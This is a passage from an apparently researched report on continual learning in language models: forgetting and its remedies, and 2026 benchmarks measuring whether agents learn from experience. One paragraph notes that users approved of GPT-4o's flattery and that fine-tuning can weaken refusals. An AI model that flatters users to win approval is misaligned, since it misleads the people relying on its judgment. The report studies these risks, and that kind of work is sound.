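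Both lines of work found that self-distillation kept more than supervised fine-tuning did. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three tasks, supervised fine-tuning averaged 0 afterward, compared with 11.6 for self-distillation (SDPO) and 71.8 for reinforcement learning (GRPO). Shenfeld and colleagues had not shown that self-distillation would keep as much as reinforcement learning. To separate the causes, someone would have to train the same model on the same tasks at the same learning rate, once with expert demonstrations and once with its own solutions.

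### Remedies and what they cost

*Replaying old data.* If training had kept including domestic invoices, the two-weight model would have reached $a=1$ and $b=2$. In the 8-billion-weight mathematics run, replaying past successes cut the loss from 17.5 points to 4.5 and raised the final score from 34.4% to 41.3%, even though the model gained less along the way. But replay protects only the skills that the stored data covers. A company that adapts an open model rarely has the model's original training data, and clients may ask the company to erase their records. Shen and colleagues also relied on a program to identify the successes worth keeping.

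Penalties for drift need less storage, but the familiar ones are unreliable. A KL penalty on the new task made the models in Luo and colleagues' experiments learn less without consistently helping them remember. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for old tasks:

$$\tfrac12\sum_k F_k(\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k)^2$$

Here $\tilde\theta_k$ is a weight's old value and $F_k$ estimates how sensitive the old behaviour is to it. In tests reported in *CFA* (2026), EWC was among the best methods for a 2-billion-weight model learning to answer medical questions. When a 4-billion-weight model learned the same task with EWC, its score on reading documents fell from 64.4% to 3.8%. The estimates $F_k$ hold only near the old weights and can mislead once training moves away from them.

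Luo and colleagues' own method, CPO, marks the weights that changed most during each task and discourages changes to them during later tasks. After all five tasks, it scored 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best of the other reinforcement learning methods. But in *CFA*'s puzzle test, CPO's gain on the new task was only 63% of the typical gain for reinforcement learning methods. The set of protected weights also keeps growing. If each update protected a random 1% of the weights, 200 updates would protect 87% of them, so CPO could itself cause a loss of plasticity.

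A developer can remove an adapter and get the original model back, but further training can still overwrite the lessons stored in the adapter. While it is in place, an adapter can also damage the model's other skills, as the LoRA in Lin and colleagues' experiment did. Using a new adapter for each lesson avoids overwriting, but the system then has to choose among hundreds of adapters, and the lessons can't easily build on one another.

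The last remedy is to go back to a saved version, either fully or partly. Wang and colleagues averaged the weights from before and after SDPO's mathematics training. The competition mathematics score fell from 56.4% to 51.7%, while the GPQA score recovered from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to its original level. The quick recovery is further evidence that much of what looks lost is still in the model. Averaging repeatedly is less attractive, because if a developer averaged with the original model after every weekly update, each lesson's contribution to the weights would halve every week and fall to about a thousandth after ten weeks.

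A developer could instead return to the original model each week and train it on all the lessons so far, in shuffled order. The experiment with saved attempts suggests that this would reduce forgetting. Over a year, the developer would have to train on 1,378 weeks' worth of lessons rather than 52, and keep every record.

### Does safety training survive?

A model's refusal to help with a cyberattack is also a learned behaviour, and further training can weaken it. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning chat models on harmless instructions could make them more likely to answer harmful requests, even when nobody was trying to remove the safeguards. A firm that uses its assistant for bookkeeping might not notice such a change, because the work gives the assistant few occasions to refuse anything.

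The 2026 experiments give only indirect evidence on this. Luo and colleagues included POPE, which checks whether a model claims to see objects that aren't in a picture. After training on five tasks, Qwen3-VL-4B's score fell from 87.2% to 80.8% with GSPO, the strongest ordinary method on the new tasks, but only to 87.1% with CPO. So training on unrelated work made the model less truthful about pictures, and CPO prevented most of the damage by protecting the right weights. Neither their tests nor those of Wang and colleagues measured refusals, resistance to manipulation or honesty under pressure.

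A model can lose a skill with little change in its average score. If one of eleven test scores fell from 90% to zero, the average would drop by only about eight points, and gains on other tests could offset that drop. Safety behaviour therefore needs its own limits, which a new version must meet however much better it has become at the job. Live training adds another risk, because users may reward behaviour that safety training was meant to prevent, as they did when they approved of GPT-4o's flattery.

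### Three hundred updates

The sequences in these experiments had three to five tasks. A convincing test would follow one large model through 300 daily updates on real work, such as a year of corrections from an accountancy firm and a software team. Researchers would compare plain updates, replay, a drift penalty and adapters on the same sequence. At several points, they would also retrain the original model on all the lessons so far, to show how much a model of that size could hold at once.

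At each of these points, they would test old skills on fresh cases and compare the results with the original model's, because comparing them with the previous version's would miss a slow decline. They would report the worst losses and the safety results separately from the average. They would also check whether a new skill learned in the tenth update still worked after the three-hundredth, using cases similar but not identical to the original.

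To measure the model's ability to learn, researchers would copy it after 0, 100, 200 and 300 updates and train each copy on the same unfamiliar skill. They would not use these copies again, and they would repeat the test with different skills. If the first copy needed 500 examples to reach 80% and the last needed 1,000, the model would be learning half as fast, even if its scores on old skills had not dropped.

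How the loss changes over repeated updates matters as much as its size. A loss of two points after ten updates would be tolerable if it was still two points after 300. If it had grown to 40 points, firms would have to use files to store most of what their assistants learn, or pay repeatedly to retrain from the original model.

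## Do today's agents learn from experience? What the measurements show

Nobody has yet followed one large model through hundreds of updates on real work. But in 2026, several research groups gave agents long tasks, or long series of tasks, and measured whether experience improved their work. The models' weights stayed fixed in these tests, so the agents could learn only through their context, notes and the files they left behind.

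### Telling learning from a good score

Suppose a bookkeeping assistant files 90% of a new client's invoices correctly. It may have learned the client's habits, or it may already have had the skill. A score that rises from 70% to 90% over a month is more encouraging, but the later invoices may simply have been easier. A second run on the same invoices, with the assistant's memory wiped before each one, provides a stateless baseline. Prior skill and easy invoices help both runs equally, so neither can explain a higher score in the run with memory.

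When an agent spends a whole day on one problem, such as making a program faster, researchers usually record its best result so far. That number can never fall, and luck alone tends to raise it. If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a good solution, six independent attempts have a 47% chance of producing at least one. To control for this, researchers split the same total time into several short, independent attempts, erase everything between them and keep the best result. If the agent does better in one continuous run than in these restarts, it has gained something from continuing beyond extra chances to be lucky.

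Gains on different tasks come in different units, such as profit, accuracy or steps saved. Normalised gain puts them on one scale by dividing each gain by the room for improvement:

$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r_{\text{exp}}-\bar r_{\text{base}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{exp}}$ is the average score with experience, $\bar r_{\text{base}}$ is the stateless baseline and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. A system that scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, on a task with a maximum of 1.0, has gained 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, a normalised gain of 25%. One that goes from 0.8 to 0.9 has a normalised gain of 50%, although its score rose by only half as much. The system with the highest normalised gain may still perform worse than others, so a firm choosing an assistant would want to see the plain scores as well.

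### Series of tasks with hidden rules

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) applies the stateless baseline to six kinds of work: fixing a shared codebase, querying a database, forecasting furniture sales, estimating patient survival, monitoring radio signals and playing poker. (CL-bench, by Dou and colleagues, is a different benchmark.) The problems in each series share a hidden structure that the agent can discover only by working on them. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) explains that a series of existing exam questions wouldn't work, because solving one competition mathematics problem may not help with the next.

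In the database series, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those 15 it leaves unused. The database has confusing conventions, such as storing prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers them should need fewer queries, and going from 12 to 9 would raise its reward from 0.2 to 0.4. Halfway through the series, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so the agent also has to notice that some of what it learned is now wrong.

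The highest normalised gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context and no special memory system. This shows that current agents can learn from experience without changes to their weights. It's hard to say whether 25.4% is low. On tasks where 100% means a perfect score, no learner could reach it, because even the best one starts the first problem with no experience and has to spend some effort finding the hidden structure. The benchmark also has no human scores yet for comparison.

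The same system learned clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring but gained very little on poker, the codebase or the patient studies. In radio monitoring, remembering that a transmitter is silent is enough to improve the next report. None of the systems found the hidden structure in the patient studies, although experts had judged it learnable. Correlations in the data seem to have misled the agents.

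Asawa and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that plain context outperforms systems dedicated to managing memory. The table compares the five systems that used GPT-5.4, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper provides them. It also gives the figures from a later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*.

| System with GPT-5.4 | Gain in the June 2026 paper (%) | Gain on the later leaderboard (%) | Cost per run |
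|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.9 | $18 |
| Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 22.4 | $18 |
| Codex | 14.6 | 12.0 | $27 |
| ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 7.7 | $63 |
| Notepad | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 15.6 | $14 |

ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons, did worse than plain context and cost more than three times as much. But Mem0, which retrieves selected memories, gained as much as plain context in the paper and slightly more on the leaderboard. Plain context still had a higher overall score than Mem0, which implies that Mem0 started from a lower baseline.

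The leaderboard lists the same 12 systems as the paper at the same costs, so Snorkel AI probably rescored the existing runs. The notepad's gain doubled, and Sonnet 4.6 with plain context now ties with Claude Code at 24.1%. If rescoring can change the results this much, the ranking of the memory systems is still very uncertain. The newest models listed, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also well behind the best models of December 2026.

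To find out where learning broke down, the researchers looked separately at the first problem after each change in the environment, where a gain means that old experience still helped in new conditions. ACE and plain context with GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing there, so nearly all their gain came from practice under unchanged conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most but was slower to take in new information.

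Asawa describes a failure of each kind. One agent concluded from feedback that its sales forecast was too high and lowered it. It then decided the new forecast was too low and returned to the original instead of trying something in between. Another agent had the information it needed in a notepad but wrongly dismissed it as coming from "a different study schema that doesn't apply here", so a better memory wouldn't have helped.

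None of the systems in the comparison changed its weights, so the results can't show whether self-distillation or test-time training would do better. Asawa favours methods that change the weights and plans to add some to the benchmark.

### A day on one problem

An agent can learn a lot about one problem without learning anything that helps it with the next. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures learning within a single task. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal proofs and games, and agents get at least 12 hours for each. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours per task. The agent can run unlimited tests of its own and submit work to a hidden judge, which returns a score or comments. The system also scores the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the result, so researchers can see progress between submissions.

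One experiment gave Claude Opus 4.8 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six two-hour attempts with nothing carried over. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points out of 100, while the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1. Repeated chances to get lucky therefore can't explain the 6.9-point lead.

But the continuous agent kept its unfinished work as well as its memory, so its lead doesn't measure learning alone. A builder who spends twelve hours on one wall will get further than any of six builders who each spend two hours on a separate wall, even if none of them gets better at bricklaying. To separate the two effects, researchers could give the half-finished files to an agent with no memory of the work.

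A run by GPT-5.5 shows the learning more clearly. The agent had to reproduce the analysis of the first detected gravitational wave, the signal from two merging black holes. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. When broad changes stopped helping, it compared the scores for separate parts of the work and found that its estimate of how the black holes moved was the weakest. It spent an hour on that part, and 17 submissions raised its score from 64.2 to 89.0. The agent then kept that solution and worked on the remaining errors.

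EdgeBench also compared context windows, using Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks. A window of 1 million tokens beat one of 200,000 by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve. The longer window helped even though the agent could also store information in files. But its lead shrank slightly as the history grew, which is a little surprising if the main benefit of a longer window is holding more experience.

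### The shape of the learning curve

Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far closely followed a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

$S_{\max}$ is the score at which the curve levels off, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to reach half that score, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With a ceiling of 60 points, a midpoint of one hour and $\beta=1$, an agent would reach 30 points after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and 55 after twelve. The fit explains 99.8% of the variation in the averages. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted scores for the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than a point.

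ByteDance Seed's explanation treats a task as a network of small parts, where solving one part helps to unlock others. If the agent has solved a share $x$ of the task, $x$ measures what it has to build on and $1-x$ what remains to be found. The rate of progress is then proportional to both:

$$\frac{dx}{d\log t}=\beta\,x(1-x)$$

Solving this equation gives the log-sigmoid curve. The curve depends on the logarithm of time because each step up in difficulty is assumed to multiply the number of things the agent has to explore.

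The theory's log-sigmoid curve fits the data, but only slightly better than three other S-shaped curves. Its error was 0.390 points, and theirs were between 0.398 and 0.404. Scores on single tasks don't follow the curve well, because they stay flat for hours and then jump. A good fit also doesn't prove that agents learn, since the best score from many attempts would rise quickly and then level off through luck alone. The evidence for learning comes from the comparison with restarts, and the curve is mainly useful for forecasting how much a few more hours of work would add.

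### Do newer models learn faster?

EdgeBench claims that agents' learning speed, measured as the number of points an agent gains in two hours, doubles about every three months. The gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Those two models alone suggest a doubling every 74 days, but the trend fitted to the two leading models at each date is slower.

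ByteDance Seed chose 18 tasks for this comparison because all the models scored about the same on their first attempt, 6.87 points on average. Newer models still took the lead, without consistently submitting more often. A larger share of their submissions improved on their previous best, which suggests that they made better use of each result.

But matching the first scores doesn't remove every advantage that comes from earlier training. If two programmers both write a first version that barely works, the one who knows more about compilers will improve it faster, even if they are equally good at learning from feedback. A faster model also fits more work into two hours. Comparing each model with its own restarts on these tasks would help separate learning from these advantages, but EdgeBench reports that comparison only for Opus 4.8.

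The sample is also small and unusual. Recent models may have improved especially fast on tasks where every model starts badly, and the other 116 tasks might show a different trend. The doubling can't go on for long, because an agent that starts near 7 points can gain at most about 93. Once the gain reaches 50, it can't double again, even if agents keep learning faster.

### Five assignments in a row

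The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is more like a job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same role. In one task, an engineer compares two versions of a chip design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix, prepares a security review and then writes a notice for customers. Later assignments use findings from earlier ones, and the agent must pass each assignment to reach the next.

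The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness. In one run, agents had a single try at each assignment. In another, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirement it had missed and could revise its work once. With this feedback and revision, the share of assignments completed rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, went from 42.2% to 47.7% and finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks.

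These figures don't show how much the agents learned from one assignment to the next, because the second run combined feedback with an extra try and both runs let agents keep what they had learned. An agent that remembers nothing but has a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reaches would finish all five in 24% of tasks and complete 46% of the assignments overall, almost exactly what Opus 5 achieved. The low completion rate is therefore poor evidence of whether agents learn. The CLE Team acknowledges that isolating what carries over between tasks would require a matched run with the harness reset before each task.

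The grading also adds some uncertainty. An AI evaluator agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual criteria, but an assignment has about 27 criteria, and a submission must satisfy all of them. If disagreements were independent, the evaluator and the humans would agree on every criterion in only about 42% of assignments. Disagreements probably cluster, and many wouldn't change the verdict, but the overall result must be less reliable than the 96.9% figure suggests.

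### Faster research, similar results

*Continual AutoResearch* (the environment described in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*) does include a reset. Agents worked through series of three to five related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. Some kept their session and files from one problem to the next, while others started each problem afresh. In one series, the agents forecast traffic on several road networks, so they could reuse a method but not a finished answer.

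The researchers measured the agent's final result and how quickly it got good results. The speed score is the agent's best score so far, averaged over the whole time limit. All scores are out of 100.

| Agent | Final score with resets | Change in final score with experience | Change in speed score with experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
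| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

Experience made every agent faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better work. The experienced agents led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, and by 1.2 points at the deadline.

Much of the speed came from reaching a first valid solution sooner. The speed score counts as zero until the agent submits one, and with experience Kimi K3 did so 9.2 minutes earlier. On a 30-minute problem, that head start adds about 22 points for an agent with Kimi's usual score, enough to explain Kimi's whole improvement. When the researchers started the clock at the first valid solution and subtracted that solution's score, experience no longer helped any of the agents. So the agents seem to have learned to set up this kind of problem quickly, but there is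 little sign that they learned to improve a solution once they had one.

Sonnet 4.6 had the weakest results without experience and gained the most from it. Stronger agents may already do so well without experience that it can add little. But most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so small differences between agents mean little.

### Ordinary work without a reset

Agents in daily use often face a series of jobs that nobody designed to build on one another. Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, recreated this by running two existing benchmarks as long sessions, one with up to 20 personal-assistant tasks on a simulated phone and the other with up to 40 real software issues from the same project. The tasks and grading were the same as in the usual version, where agents start each task afresh.

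Keeping the history changed how the agents worked more than how well they did. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 2 points of their usual success rates on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9. All three wrote 20 to 60% fewer tokens. On software issues, they inspected fewer files before editing, presumably because they already knew their way around the project. (A long history still costs something to reread, so the overall saving is smaller.)

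Reusing scripts saved effort but sometimes repeated an old mistake. One agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Across the three models, runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. This is a correlation, so harder tasks may account for part of the gap. Results also became less consistent. In eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the number of tasks that agents solved on every try fell, even when their average success rate hardly changed.

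Froger and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion weights inside such sessions. Each training example began with about 100,000 tokens of earlier work, followed by six new tasks, and the reward for each task depended partly on how well the model did on the later ones. On software issues, which were not in its training, the model did 6.0 points worse in a long session than with fresh starts, compared with 21.9 points worse for a model trained on the same assistant tasks one at a time. So training on checkable tasks can teach a model to handle its own history better if the training includes a history. Here too, the weights stayed fixed once the model was in use.

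### Why the tests disagree

Froger and colleagues also found that a longer context made agents worse. With a window of 1 million tokens, success on software issues fell below the fresh-start score by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. EdgeBench found the opposite for Opus 4.8. This newer model may simply be better at reading long inputs, but the histories also differed. In EdgeBench, the whole window concerned the problem the agent was still working on. In Froger and colleagues' test, after 30 software issues, most of the window concerned finished work, and the agent could easily mistake an old assumption for a current one. If relevance is the main reason, an assistant should keep a long history of a single negotiation but start a fresh session when it turns to unrelated invoices. Giving one model both kinds of history at the same length would show how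 much each factor matters.

The relationship between tasks may also explain why some tests find better results and others only faster ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary series of tasks, which did not guarantee any reuse, with series designed so that later tasks could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures.

On coding, the difference was large. Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists an agent without memory at 44.8%. In the series with reusable solutions, two agents with memory reached 62.5% and 66.7%. In an ordinary series, an agent with another memory design scored 44.5%, no better than the agent without memory.

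Memory can also lower an agent's success rate when the tasks have little in common. Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream* covers an ordinary series of simulated science tasks. An agent without memory succeeded 64.4% of the time, while two memory designs scored about 59%. The best design, which filters out unreliable experiences before storing them, reached only 66.7%.

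Across most of the results, experience seems to improve the quality of an agent's work when it reveals something the agent needs and couldn't quickly rediscover, such as a database's odd conventions or the solution to a smaller part of the problem. When the agent could solve the task from scratch, experience seems mostly to save time. The benefit also depends on how much time the agent has. In Continual AutoResearch, experience improved GPT-5.6 Sol's final results less as the time limit rose from 15 minutes to an hour, because the agent that started without it had time to catch up.

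This would make experience most useful to the bookkeeping assistant for learning facts that exist only inside the firm. The assistant could probably work out how to reconcile a bank statement again every morning, with some extra work, but without a record it might never rediscover that one supplier always sends its credit notes to the wrong address.

### Which skills the tests leave out

These benchmarks best cover local knowledge, such as the conventions of an unfamiliar database, the layout of a company's codebase or a client's preferences. The results are good evidence that agents can learn some of it without changes to their weights.

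These measurements are much weaker evidence about learning from slow outcomes. The sales series in Continual Learning Bench covers about five years of data, and the medical series involves patient survival, but the agent gets feedback as soon as it submits each forecast. A real sales manager would wait months for the figures and might have changed jobs by then. In the gravitational-wave task, the agent had to wait only two minutes between submissions. An agent that can test an idea 224 times in a day is working under conditions that already suit reinforcement learning, even if its weights don't change.

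Some tests do include work whose quality is hard to judge. EdgeBench has 19 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and healthcare, with comments meant to resemble a client's review. The Continual Learning Exam also grades professional documents, but each of its criteria had to allow one clear verdict, which keeps disputed questions out of the score. An agent can learn from this feedback that it left out a required table, but not that an experienced partner would have advised the client against the whole plan.

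The tests also rarely require agents to learn new concepts, and none resembles learning linear algebra from scratch. The agents had to discover unfamiliar facts about databases, shops and radio channels, but they already knew what those things were.

Asawa wants to extend Continual Learning Bench to longer series and to outcomes that a program can't easily check. One possible test would measure whether an assistant learns what a particular person wants by working with them. Running it with thousands of real people would be slow and expensive, so the obvious substitute is a model that plays the user. Asawa doubts that current models can imitate users well enough.
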